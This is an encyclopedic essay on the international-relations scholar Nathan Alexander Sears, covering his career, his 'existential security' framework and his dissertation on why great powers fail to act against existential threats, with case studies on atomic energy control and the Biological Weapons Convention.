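# Nathan Alexander Sears: his career and his work on existential threats in international relations

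## Sears's career and the field he entered

Nathan Alexander Sears was a Canadian scholar of international relations who asked why states fail to act against dangers that could end civilization or the human species. He is known for a 2020 article about "existential security", an approach to security policy that puts the survival of humanity first, and for a doctoral dissertation about why the most powerful states so rarely follow such a policy. He defended the dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022. He died at 35 on 16 March 2023 in a fire in Old Montreal, which killed seven people according to CTV News' *Seven lives lost* (2023).

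Sears earned his first degree at Western University in Ontario and a master's at Carleton University in Ottawa. Teddy Samy, director of Carleton's school of international affairs, lists him among the graduates of 2011. He then taught international relations for four years at the Universidad de Las Américas in Quito, Ecuador. In 2016 he returned to Canada to start a doctorate at the University of Toronto, where Steven Bernstein supervised his thesis. He held a Trudeau Centre fellowship in peace, conflict and justice at the university's Munk School of Global Affairs in 2017–18. In 2019–20 he was a Cadieux-Léger Fellow at Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, in its foreign policy research and foresight division.

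### The ideas he worked with

No government stands above states, a condition that scholars of international relations call international anarchy. Anarchy in this sense can coexist with a good deal of order, but nobody can force a state to keep its promises, and no police force comes when a neighbour attacks. Realists, who belong to one of the discipline's oldest traditions, conclude that states have to look after themselves and will watch one another's power closely. When one country raises an army for defence, its neighbour may think the army is meant for attack and arm as well, which can leave both less safe. Realists focus mostly on the great powers, the few strongest states, because their choices constrain those of all other states. The usual measures of a great power are military strength, wealth and standing. Sears later proposed his own measure, whether a state has the capacity to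 threaten humanity's existence.

Sears used the term "anthropogenic existential threats" for dangers of human origin that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. Nuclear war is the oldest example; others include engineered pathogens, climate change and artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers of 2002 and 2013 gave the study of such dangers much of its vocabulary, used a narrower definition. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, quote his definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. A collapse from which people recovered after a few centuries would therefore count only under Sears's definition. The wider definition makes sense for writing about security policy, since no government would treat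 the temporary loss of civilization as a minor matter.

Securitization, the idea Sears relied on most, comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their collaborators, known as the Copenhagen School. It happens when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts the claim, and measures that would normally be out of bounds become acceptable. For example, a head teacher might tell parents that a pupil may be carrying a knife and that a child could die. If the parents accept this, she may be able to start searching bags without the usual consultation or much argument about privacy. If they don't, the attempt at securitization has failed, even if the knife is real. The theory calls the thing to be protected, in this case the children's lives, the referent object.

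The audience matters a great deal in securitization. *Social Securitization Theory*, a dissertation that draws on 32 empirical studies, centers the process on exchanges between security policymakers and the outside audiences whose approval makes their measures legitimate. Audiences can also approve of security language without much action following. E-IR's *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* describes how growing security talk about climate change at the United Nations since the early 2000s moved the subject up the political agenda, though the collective efforts that followed were arguably ineffective.

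Buzan and Wæver extended the theory in 2009 to what they called macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or the whole of humanity. Nobody holds an office that can speak for humanity in the way a prime minister can invoke a country's emergency powers. In practice, the most powerful states have to agree among themselves that the threat is real and that it justifies extraordinary measures. Sears's dissertation is about why they usually do not agree.

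Sears brought this theory to existential risk studies, a small, fast-growing field that had formed around Bostrom's concept and made little use of the theory. Hobson and Corry describe the field's roots as positivist and rationalist, and its scholars had engaged little with sociology or critical work on security. These scholars treated risks as objective facts, though difficult to measure, and security as something anyone would want. Hobson and Corry credit Sears with the field's first account of how its scholars might explicitly define security and turn that definition into a policy framework. His predecessors outside the field included Bertrand Russell and John Herz, part of a group of thinkers who wrote after 1945 about nuclear weapons and the survival of civilization. Sears later put Herz's *International Politics in the Atomic Age* on a reading list for his students.

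### From power politics to existential risk

Very little of this appears in what Sears published during his first years at Toronto. E-IR's *Author profile*, from about 2017, lists his specialities as international relations theory, international security and strategic studies. His one piece for that site is a review of a book on the history of international order. He found the book entertaining but weak on theory.

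His 2017 article in *International Politics Reviews* was an argument within realism about its neoclassical branch. Neoclassical realists start from the distribution of power among states and then add domestic factors, such as public opinion or regime stability, to explain why governments in similar positions behave differently. The subtitle, "between progressive promise and degenerative dangers", takes its terms from a test proposed by the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Under this test, a research programme is progressive if revisions to a troubled theory lead to new discoveries, and degenerating if they only explain away its failures. Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, had applied the test to realism and concluded that its many amendments were a sign of degeneration.

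Neoclassical realism was an obvious target for the same charge, since each domestic factor it adds can look like another patch. In the year of Sears's article, Narizny (2017), in *On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics*, called the approach incoherent and unnecessary and told scholars to abandon it. Four years later, the contributors to *Rethinking Neoclassical Realism*, a forum assembled by Meibauer and colleagues (2021), thought it still held considerable promise. Sears's subtitle suggests that he saw some merit in each position. He kept much of the approach in his dissertation, which explains the conduct of the great powers by the distribution of power between them, the strength of domestic groups and the beliefs of leaders. These are very nearly the factors a neoclassical realist would use, applied to a question that neoclassical realists had not been asking.

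Sears wrote his next paper, "The Rising Power Dilemma," for a 2018 conference in Quito. It was still about ordinary power politics, specifically the strategic problem of emerging as a great power while a single state dominates the system. He later recommended it to students for a class on the rise of China. Also in 2018, he published *War and Peace in International Relations Theory*, a classroom simulation for teaching the subject. Games later led him into policy work and to work on a catastrophe other than war.

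In March 2019, before Sears began his fellowship there, Global Affairs Canada worked with the Department of National Defence and academic partners to run a game about an influenza pandemic. Sears was one of four people on the core development team, who described the exercise in *Serious games for serious crises* (Smith, Sears and colleagues, 2020). It was a matrix game, a format between a board game with fixed rules and free role-play. A team proposes an action, names the result it wants and gives reasons why the action should work. For example, a team might argue that deploying the army would contain an outbreak because the army has resources. Other players then add reasons for or against, such as that soldiers could stop the virus at the border, or that they could frighten infected people into hiding. A gamemaster weighs the arguments, sets the odds and rolls two dice, so good arguments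 improve a team's chances but don't guarantee success. A likely action might need a total of four or more, which comes up about 92 per cent of the time, and an unlikely one nine or more, which comes up about 28 per cent of the time.

The eighteen players, most of them civil servants, ran six fictional actors in a world called Pangea in the year 2030. The actors were three state-like regions, a global health organization with a small budget, a medical charity and a rich private foundation. All of them wanted to contain the outbreak, but their other interests differed. The first round was an international conference on preparedness, held before anyone knew what was coming. Influenza broke out in one region in the second round and spread worldwide in the third, and the players contained it in the fourth.

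At the conference, the players focused on vaccine development and an emergency fund. They got a vaccine in the third round, but by then infections had grown exponentially and poor communication had left vulnerable groups hesitant to take it. The organizers had also wanted players to practise gender-based analysis, which meant asking how an outbreak and the response to it would affect different groups of people. Although players had guidance on this in their packs and reminders in every round, only seven of the 24 actions they proposed included any such analysis. Several said afterwards that the analysis had seemed to make it harder to agree with the other teams.

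The lesson closest to Sears's later work is that cooperation was difficult at the preparedness stage and became easier as the crisis grew, when it could do less good. One player wrote that the actors "too quickly fell into a competitive mode" when they did not see how their interests aligned. Smith and colleagues concluded that health bodies should look for ways to create the incentives of a crisis before one begins. The evidence for this is thin. The players were eighteen volunteers, fourteen of whom returned the survey, and the team presented the game as a demonstration, not an experiment. The design also made the outbreak inevitable, so the game could show little about prevention. An existential threat also offers less opportunity than influenza to learn to cooperate once a crisis is under way.

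The article came out on 10 March 2020, when COVID-19 was already disrupting Sears's plans. Haydn Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, recalls that the two met in 2019 and arranged two conference panels and a visit by Sears to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, all for that month. The pandemic stopped all of them. Sears learned from it how fragile societies are, and wrote to Belfield that "we don't need millions dead to put serious pressure on social systems". In May he gave his Cambridge talk, on existential security, remotely. The talk was based on the article, which had already made his new subject public. The article was still the most cited piece in *Global Policy: Next Generation*, a venue for early-career researchers, when its editors, Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), wrote their tribute, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*.

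Sears taught existential risk as part of the study of great power politics. His online course at Toronto in the summer of 2021, *Topics in International Politics II, Great Power Politics* (Sears, 2021), spent ten of its twelve sessions on standard topics in the field, including why great powers compete, why they do or do not fight, grand strategy, alliances, and trade. Students wrote an essay on whether China's rise would be peaceful and played the great powers of the Asia-Pacific in a game that ran over several classes. The last two sessions covered existential risk. One was on nuclear weapons, and the other, on the "age of existential threats", used climate change and artificial intelligence as its cases. For the final class Sears assigned Bostrom, his supervisor Bernstein on the missing responsibility of great powers for the environment, and an article of his own. The discussion question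 was how great power politics makes the existential risks facing humanity worse or better. Students would have reached the subject of human extinction after studying Thucydides and the balance of power, and Sears seems to have come to it in much the same way.

Sears may have begun thinking about existential threats earlier than the order of his publications suggests. Scott Janzwood met him in the first week of the doctorate, and Janzwood (2023), in *Two meetings*, remembers that Sears's ideas about why great powers fail to deal with existential risks were already starting to take shape. If so, his interest dates back to 2016, about four years before his published work on the subject. Janzwood was writing some seven years later and knew what Sears had gone on to do, so his recollection deserves a little caution, but it is the best evidence for the date.

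There is even less information about why Sears chose to study existential threats. Bernstein told CTV News that Sears's passion was research and academia, "where he thought he could make the most difference", which explains his choice of a university career but not his choice of subject. Neither man mentions an event, a book or a teacher that led Sears to it.

No source documents a post after Sears's doctorate. CTV News gave his position as the Cadieux-Léger fellowship, but he held that in 2019–20, and neither Lecavalier and Stiles nor Belfield names a later employer. Belfield writes that in early 2023 Sears was turning his dissertation into a book and had proposed a paper on artificial intelligence and great power politics. Belfield was hoping to persuade him to come to Cambridge.

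On 15 March 2023, the day before the fire, Sears spoke at the annual convention of the International Studies Association in Montreal on why states fail to "securitize" existential threats to humanity. A panel with almost the same title had been cancelled three years earlier because of the pandemic, and flight cancellations reduced this one from five speakers to two. Janzwood, who had met Sears once before, heard him present a finished theory based on the ideas that had been taking shape in 2016.

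## Existential security: his case for protecting humanity as a whole

Sears's 2020 *Global Policy* article "Existential Security", the basis for his Cambridge talk, argues that protecting humanity is a task for security policy. He had to establish this before he could ask why states fail to protect humanity.

Sears's argument starts from his definition of anthropogenic existential threats, which covers only dangers of human origin and so leaves out asteroids and supervolcanoes. The restriction makes some sense in a paper about policy, because people can choose whether to build a weapon but not whether a volcano erupts. But it fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the argument. If the goal is to protect humankind, an asteroid large enough to end it should matter as much as a war that would.

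Sears then argued that these dangers are a matter of security. He took security to mean protection from threats to the survival of some referent object, which need not be a state. Hobson and Corry quote his view that this logic is "unchanged by variation in its empirical content". A danger that could end humanity is therefore a security problem in the same sense as an invasion that could end a country. That doesn't mean governments should call it one, since securitization brings dangers as well as money and urgency. Sears thought the benefits were worth having, and Hobson and Corry describe his view of security as largely positive.

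### Why the existing frameworks fall short

Sears thought that governments' two existing frameworks for security policy, national security and human security, both had serious limitations. Human security moves the focus from the state to people. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, quotes a definition by the political scientist Roland Paris that covers the survival of "individuals, groups, and societies" but does not mention humanity as a whole. The concept is also broad enough to include hunger, crime, disease and repression, and a government working through all of these could easily leave an unlikely catastrophe until last.

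Not everyone accepts that human security fails here. A 2022 article in Horizons calls it the necessary framework for preventing pandemics, protecting the climate and eliminating the threat from nuclear weapons. The article mainly criticizes nations for spending vast sums on arsenals instead of looking after people, and Sears could have agreed with nearly all of that. The disagreement is about priorities, specifically whether caring for individuals will lead governments to deal with extinction risks anyway, or whether everyday harms will crowd those risks out and make a separate framework necessary.

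Governments concerned with national security rank threats by the harm they would do to their own state, and usually look for the source in another state. Sears argued that applying this approach to existential threats could make them worse. Suppose a government treats engineered pathogens as a weapon that a rival might use, and sets up a secret laboratory to study what the rival could make. The rival learns of the laboratory, takes it for a weapons programme and starts its own. Both countries now have more dangerous pathogens and more people who know how to make them, and everybody faces a higher risk of an accident.

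National interest and human survival coincide in the end, since no state would survive the end of humanity. Arguably, then, a sensible national security policy would cover existential threats already. Belfield draws much this lesson from Sears in *Nathan Sears*, where he writes that "existential security is national security". But a government deciding on its next programme may not notice, because each state gets the whole advantage of a dangerous programme and shares the danger with everyone else. If ten states each ran a programme that added a one-in-a-thousand chance of global catastrophe every year, each might think its own contribution tolerable. Together they would produce a risk of about 1 per cent a year, or roughly 63 per cent over a century.

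Sears compared the frameworks by scale, referent object, priority threats and means. In the table, the referent object and threats under existential security come from his article. The means under national security come from his second article on the subject, and the human security column follows common usage. The long time horizon for existential security comes from *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), which develops the framework for nuclear weapons. The remaining entries are inferences from the general ideas.

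| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The nation-state | Individuals and communities | Humankind |
| Threats | Mainly rival states | Hunger, disease, violence, repression | Dangers of human making that could end civilization or the species |
| Means | War, military force, the balance of power | Development, aid, protection of rights | Exceptional measures suited to the threat |
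| Who acts | Each state, alone or with allies | Governments, international bodies, charities | States together, as no world body has the authority |
| Time | The present and foreseeable rivalry | People's daily lives | The long-term future of the species |

### How weapons decide what security can work

The second article gives a deeper reason for thinking that national security has stopped working. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (Sears, 2021) uses the political scientist Daniel Deudney's theory of historical security materialism. Its vocabulary is adapted from Marx, who thought that a society's productive technology limits which economic and political arrangements can last. Sears replaced Marx's forces of production with the forces of destruction, meaning the material means of destruction in a given period. These forces determine which "modes of protection" can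 keep people safe, which political units and structures are viable, and which doctrines of security make sense. When the forces of destruction change and the rest stays the same, the result is what Sears, following Marx, called a contradiction.

Nuclear weapons are an example of this. In an age of muskets and cannon, a state could put an army between an attacker and its population, so the territorial state was a reasonable unit of protection and self-help was a reasonable doctrine. The United States tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1953. By the end of the decade both were acquiring missiles that could carry such weapons between continents, and the American stockpile had grown from 832 weapons in 1952 to 12,305 in 1959, according to figures in Considine. No army could block such an attack, so the superpowers turned to deterrence, in which a state protects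 its people by threatening to destroy the attacker's population.

Deterrence preserved much of the old system. States were still its units and still balanced against one another, and national security was still the dominant doctrine. A defender of that doctrine could fairly say that it had adapted.

Nuclear winter makes this harder to maintain. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, and harvests could fail for years in places far from the fighting. A state that destroyed its enemy's entire arsenal in a surprise attack might still starve, and so might a neutral country with no nuclear weapons. Sears called this condition "survival interdependence" and concluded from it that security is better understood as the survival of humanity.

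NTI's *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (2023) found that some members of the American defence community in the 1980s feared that nuclear winter could undermine the credibility of deterrence, partly because of "boomerang" effects on the country using the weapons. A threat to retaliate is harder to believe if carrying it out would starve one's own population. But the risk of starvation also gives an enemy another reason not to strike first, so the net effect on deterrence is unclear. Deterrence also offers no protection against a war that begins through accident or misjudgement.

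The example depends on how bad the famine would be. Lewis-Jones reports in *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?* that several models predict billions of deaths. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out that nobody has calibrated crop models to nuclear winter conditions. It also finds that rapid, large-scale intervention could prevent the famine that would otherwise follow, although even a smaller exchange would severely disrupt trade. Such an intervention would require a great deal of international cooperation just after a nuclear war. The evidence supports the possibility of civilizational collapse much better than that of extinction, but the possibility of collapse is enough for Sears's definition. His broader point about interdependence would also hold if the winter were milder.

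A larger weakness is that the theory predicts what would be viable, but states can keep doing unviable things for a long time. Thermonuclear weapons have existed for more than seventy years, and Considine observes that they have brought about neither a world state nor an apocalypse. Marx expected a particular class to have both the motive and the strength to resolve the contradictions of capitalism, but Sears's materialism has no equivalent. Governments may see that the old doctrines have failed and still have no safe way to be the first to give them up. To explain their conduct, Sears had to turn to politics, which he did in his dissertation.

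Sears also looked for signs of the same mismatch beyond Earth. *Social science perspective on the Fermi paradox* describes the paradox as the absence of any visible activity by technologically advanced civilizations other than our own. In "Anarchy, Technology, and the Self-Destruction Hypothesis", Sears proposed that intelligent species acquire the means to destroy themselves before they build political structures that could prevent it. The absence of visible civilizations is weak evidence for this hypothesis. If a thousand civilizations had arisen and 99 per cent had destroyed themselves, about ten would remain, so self-destruction would have to be almost universal to explain the absence alone. Other explanations could also account for it. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), discussing the paper "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", concludes that there aren't very many aliens. Corbet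 (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, prefers the explanation that the galaxy has a modest number of civilizations with unremarkable technology. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggest that rapid expansion across a galaxy may be unsustainable, and call it premature to conclude that humans have the galaxy's only advanced civilization. Sears may be right that technology outpaces politics on Earth, but that claim has to be supported with evidence from our own civilization.

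### Who defines humanity

Sears's talk in May 2020 provoked a long debate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a draft paper disagreeing with him. According to Belfield, securitization might be necessary to get governments to act and cooperate, but it could also justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies. Hobson and Corry, one of whom works at the centre, later published the fullest account of this worry.

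People have long disagreed about who belongs to "humanity", and have at various times classed others as savages and grouped them with nature. Treating everyone as a single endangered population can also hide that some people produce extreme risks and others are more exposed to them. A fishing community in the Pacific and a government with thousands of warheads are both part of humanity, but their positions are very different. Sears's measure of a great power partly addresses this by singling out the states able to threaten everyone else, but it doesn't give the fishing community any say in what happens.

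Hobson and Corry also object that Sears pays too little attention to the difference between threats and risks. A threat is direct and imminent, with a clear causal chain leading to harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that might make some future harm possible. Those conditions are nearly endless, so a policy of securing people against risks can spread into almost any area of life. They cite Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper about technologies that could make devastation easy, as a case where this reasoning leads to planet-wide surveillance and pre-emptive policing. The objection applies less to a missile on alert, which is clearly a threat, than to an engineered pathogen that nobody has made yet, which is a risk and could require monitoring many biologists to prevent.

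Finally, they criticise the claim that the logic of security stays the same whatever it protects. Ole Wæver took that logic from how states practised national security in the decades after the Second World War, which involved emergencies, enemies and a sovereign who decides. Hobson and Corry doubt that the logic can be separated from that setting and from the state. They fear that a "global security elite" would act in humanity's name while serving the interests of the already powerful.

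I think this is the most serious of the three problems, because Sears's framework has no procedure for deciding when an emergency exists or has ended.

But the present arrangement has the same defect, because a few nuclear-armed governments already impose a danger on everyone else without having asked for their consent.

Sears had made part of this criticism himself, three years before Hobson and Corry published theirs. In September 2020 he sent Belfield an article by Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury about the white and Western assumptions behind stories of the end of the world. He noted that his own bibliographies consisted of "mostly white Anglo men like myself". He also thought that the field's attention to the far future could lead it to discount the present, including the ways indigenous societies have survived attempts to destroy them. His work, he wrote, was "guilty of papering-over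 difference" to create a humanity that policy could protect. Different communities might fear different things and imagine different responses, so calling existential risk a global priority would require a truly global discussion. Belfield published these remarks after Sears's death. In them Sears concedes the point about who defines humanity, but he doesn't address the worry about state power. A global discussion would also be slow, which is a difficulty for a framework built around emergencies.

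### Nuclear weapons and the goal of survival

Lewis-Jones applies the framework to the American-led international order, where the case for it is clearest. He argues that this order cannot provide existential security because it relies on nuclear deterrence. He cites fifteen wargames about a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, three of which ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. Wargames are a poor guide to how likely such an exchange is, but these show that players under pressure can escalate that far.

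He then asks why states keep a practice that endangers their own survival. His answer is ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Confronting a familiar enemy can provide that sense even while it makes the state physically less safe. States with nuclear weapons have come to see themselves as nuclear powers, and disarmament would upset that identity. Lewis-Jones hopes the same need can be used to support disarmament. A liberal state that threatens mass killing contradicts its own values, so disarming could restore its identity at home. Abroad, the great powers could move to "common security", seeking safety together with rivals instead of against them.

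Lewis-Jones infers too quickly that survival cannot be what drives nuclear states, given that deterrence puts survival at risk. A government may believe that disarming while its rivals stay armed would be even riskier, and so keep its deterrent because it wants to survive. Identity may make deterrence harder to give up, but fear is enough to explain why states keep it. Verified reductions on both sides would address that fear directly. Deudney favours strong arms control of this kind without a world state, whereas Campbell Craig thinks that only a world state with control of all the weapons of war would be enough.

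Lewis-Jones also changes the framework by making its success depend on states coming to see existential security as part of their national interest. This brings back some of the thinking Sears wanted to replace, but it's probably realistic, since only states could carry out the policy. His other change is to say that existential security dismisses the value of futures in which advanced civilization has collapsed, which Sears's definition doesn't require. One can think collapse is a catastrophe worth extraordinary efforts to prevent and still care a great deal about the people who would live after it. In his doctoral research, Lewis-Jones is combining Sears's framework with Rita Floyd's work on when securitization is morally justified, which could supply some of the limits that Hobson and Corry found missing.

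Considine questions the view, shared by Sears, Lewis-Jones and the defenders of deterrence, that survival is the proper goal of nuclear politics. She doesn't discuss Sears, but her argument bears directly on his. Nuclear-armed states justify their weapons as guarantees of survival. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not say whether using them would be unlawful when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". Survival has thus become a reason for threatening to destroy everything, and Considine thinks that supporters of disarmament use the same logic when they appeal to the survival of humanity.

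She adds that focusing on a future apocalypse distracts from harm already done. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, yet people commonly say that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. American tests in the Pacific between 1946 and 1958 averaged the explosive power of about 1.6 Hiroshima bombs a day. For communities that lost their land or their health to testing and uranium mining, the catastrophe is partly in the past. An account of existential security that began with those communities would be rather different from the one Sears published, though perhaps closer to the one he was considering in September 2020.

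Considine's argument is weaker against the goal of human survival than against the goal of state survival. A government can claim that it must risk a nuclear war to save the state, but it can hardly claim that it must risk one to save humanity, since the war itself would threaten humanity. Her warning applies better to other measures. A great power could invoke human survival to justify attacking a country whose laboratories it considered dangerous, and Sears's framework does not settle whether it could legitimately be used this way.

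## Why great powers fail to protect humanity: his dissertation

A policy of existential security would have to come from states, and Sears thought a few mattered far more than the rest. In a 2021 paper, he examined whether China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had the material capacity to destroy humanity. He counted a state as a great power if its own capabilities posed an existential threat to humanity through nuclear war, climate change or artificial intelligence. Only China, Russia and the United States met this definition.

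The usual measures could easily give a different list. Germany and Japan have larger economies than Russia, while Britain and France have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Sears concluded that the system is multipolar, meaning it has more than two great powers, and that the three on his list bear a special responsibility for the dangers they create. Belfield, in *Nathan Sears*, credits the paper with prompting further research on who creates existential risk and in whose interest.

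The threshold is hard to set, particularly for China. In early 2021 the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, including retired ones. China had roughly 350 and France about 290, so a threshold low enough to include China on warheads alone would nearly include France. China's case is stronger if its greenhouse gas emissions and AI industry are counted, but these are different kinds of capacity. Russia could start a nuclear war in an afternoon, while no country's emissions would be likely to end civilization without everyone else's, and no AI system of 2021 could have ended it.

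The test also works badly for the past. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, too few to threaten humanity, so by this standard the world had no great powers then. Sears's historical cases only make sense under the ordinary meaning of "great power".

### How a credible warning fails

Sears's dissertation is titled *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. Belfield cites it under 2022, the year of the defence, and Lewis-Jones cites it under 2023, from the ProQuest database.

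Sears's dissertation seeks to explain what he called macrosecuritization failure. This occurs when someone with "a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy" on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do too little to reduce or neutralize the danger. The definition excludes dangers nobody noticed, warnings from people without such a claim, and warnings that offered no remedy.

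Since no world body can act for humanity, the great powers collectively decide how to respond to a warning that humanity is in danger. Sears argued that two descriptions of the danger compete for their attention. Suppose one adviser tells an American president in 1945 that the atomic bomb endangers everyone, so all countries should put it under common control. Another tells him that a Soviet bomb would endanger the United States, so the country should guard its secrets and stay ahead. Sears called the first account humanity securitization and the second national securitization. Both advisers think the bomb is terribly dangerous and want extraordinary measures, but the president cannot follow both because common control would require sharing the secrets.

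The great powers may be able to agree on common action if humanity securitization prevails among them. If national securitization prevails, they compete, and macrosecuritization fails because fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat. It can therefore fail even when leaders are neither ignorant nor complacent. Stronger warnings could even make things worse if each government takes them as a reason to get the dangerous technology before its rivals do.

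According to Sears, three conditions influence which account wins:

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** A government that expects to lose ground, or sees a brief chance to gain some, has more reason to treat a new technology as a matter of rivalry.
- **The power and interests of domestic groups.** Scientists, soldiers, officials and companies all try to persuade the people whose approval a government needs, and some have much better access than others.
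- **The beliefs of political leaders about threats.** Two leaders in the same position may disagree about whether the weapon or the rival is the greater danger.

### Atomic energy, 1942–1946

Sears's first long case runs from the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, to the deadlock in the first negotiations about controlling it. The warnings started before there was a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt separately and urged them to approach the Soviet Union early about common control. That September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to look into Bohr's activities.

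Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the problem as preventing destructive uses of atomic energy and an arms race while sharing its benefits widely. This was difficult because peaceful and military uses overlap. A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, which can go into a bomb. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal therefore proposed in March 1946 that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving safer work to individual countries. A 1948 lecture in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Atomic Energy Control* explains that the authority would have needed to know more about weapons science than any other group in the world to guard against secret violations.

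Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the UN talks, presented the plan that June, telling the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He added to the committee's proposal a condition that no country could use a veto in matters of atomic control. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

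The distribution of power was unstable during these years. The war had destroyed Germany and Japan as great powers and left Britain close to bankruptcy. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb that could not last, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in the middle of Europe. Whichever order the two sides chose for disarmament and inspections, one of them would have been unprotected during the transition. Under the Baruch Plan, the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviets opened their mines and laboratories to inspectors. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have had both the bombs and a good map of Soviet industry. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they knew whether anyone else was building one.

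American groups were active on both sides of the argument. *Splitting the Atom and Uniting the World* (2025) examines the campaign for a world government that veterans of the Manhattan Project pursued from the end of the war until the first Soviet test in 1949. These scientists had great prestige but much less influence over the officials and senators who would have had to approve an agreement. In the summer of 1946, with the UN talks barely under way, Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that sharply restricted the exchange of atomic information with other countries. A public campaign like the scientists' was impossible in the Soviet Union, where Stalin had put Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, in charge of the bomb.

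Leaders' beliefs are harder to sort into two camps. Los Alamos National Laboratory records that J. Robert Oppenheimer, its wartime director, wanted to avoid an arms race at all costs and hoped the bomb would make war obsolete. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb; they took four. An official who believed Groves would have seen little reason to hurry into an agreement. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, adds that the plan's supporters feared an aggressor could always win by hitting cities with relatively few atomic weapons, against which there would be no defence. That fear was a reason for common control, but because the feared aggressor was another state, it was also a reason to keep one's own bombs until the controls had been shown to work.

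The case fits Sears's theory well. It's less useful for showing which condition mattered most, because the first two clearly favored national securitization and leaders' beliefs mostly did too. Stalin may also have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. If so, the scientists could have won over Washington and changed the American proposal without changing the result. Sears could accept this, since his theory requires agreement among the great powers, not just a change of mind in one.

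### Biological weapons, 1968–1972

The Biological Weapons Convention was Sears's example of success. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and attached a strong stigma to them, but it had no means of enforcement and let states keep stockpiles. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before there was any treaty, and ended the American offensive programme. The Soviet Union had insisted on handling the two kinds of weapons together, but gave way in 1971. The Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons.

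All three conditions were more favourable than in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached a rough nuclear balance and were negotiating the first agreement to limit their strategic weapons, which they signed in May 1972. Neither country's position depended on biological weapons, since a government that gave up its anthrax would still have its missiles. Few senior American officers were attached to weapons that acted slowly and depended on the wind. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who wanted to abolish them, knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. Bohr had reached Roosevelt through a similar connection, the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter, so the officers' indifference probably mattered more than Meselson's access.

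Nixon's stated beliefs also fit. He said that humanity already carried too many of the seeds of its own destruction, an unusually clear example of humanity securitization for a president. But his government had another reason to give up biological weapons. They were cheap compared with nuclear weapons, so they offered more to weaker countries than to the United States. Giving them up served both national interest and human survival, so it is difficult to know whether the appeal to humanity had much influence on the decision.

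### The shorter cases

Sears also looked more briefly at seven other attempts at macrosecuritization. He classed nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole and nuclear winter as at least partial successes, and global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity as failures. Artificial intelligence, his third long case, was also a failure.

Besides being talked about in similar ways, the successes all required the great powers to give up fairly little. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, while other members agreed to do without. Chemical companies found substitutes for the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts to their arsenals in the years after the nuclear winter research, but neither gave up deterrence.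 Success in the other cases would have meant replacing fossil fuels, changing how countries use land, or abandoning nuclear weapons. Perhaps great powers agree to protect humanity when they have to give up little, and the narrative of humanity securitization prevails for the same reason.

Sears could reply, in part, that what a government considers a sacrifice depends on what it thinks it is protecting. It may see a nuclear arsenal as a vital asset or a terrible liability, depending on which narrative it accepts. This is plausible for weapons but less so for refrigerants, because a company could calculate the cost of replacing them. A better test would be a case in which great powers gave up something they valued highly because they feared for humanity, but none of the ten cases clearly fits.

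### What counts as a success

Belfield would have liked to argue with Sears about whether the Biological Weapons Convention should be classified as a success. The Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever, which Belfield says was the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. The Convention had no inspection system that might have exposed the programme. By Sears's own definition, a response that leaves the danger larger than before looks like a failure.

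The Convention still achieved something, since the American programme ended and most countries came to regard these weapons as illegitimate. Sears's conditions also help to explain the Soviet cheating. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that the new molecular biology had military uses, and Soviet officials doubted that the Americans had really stopped. So a domestic group and leaders' beliefs favoured national securitization in Moscow, even though the public agreement suggested the opposite. The cheating therefore supports Sears's theory, but it also makes it hard to call the case a success.

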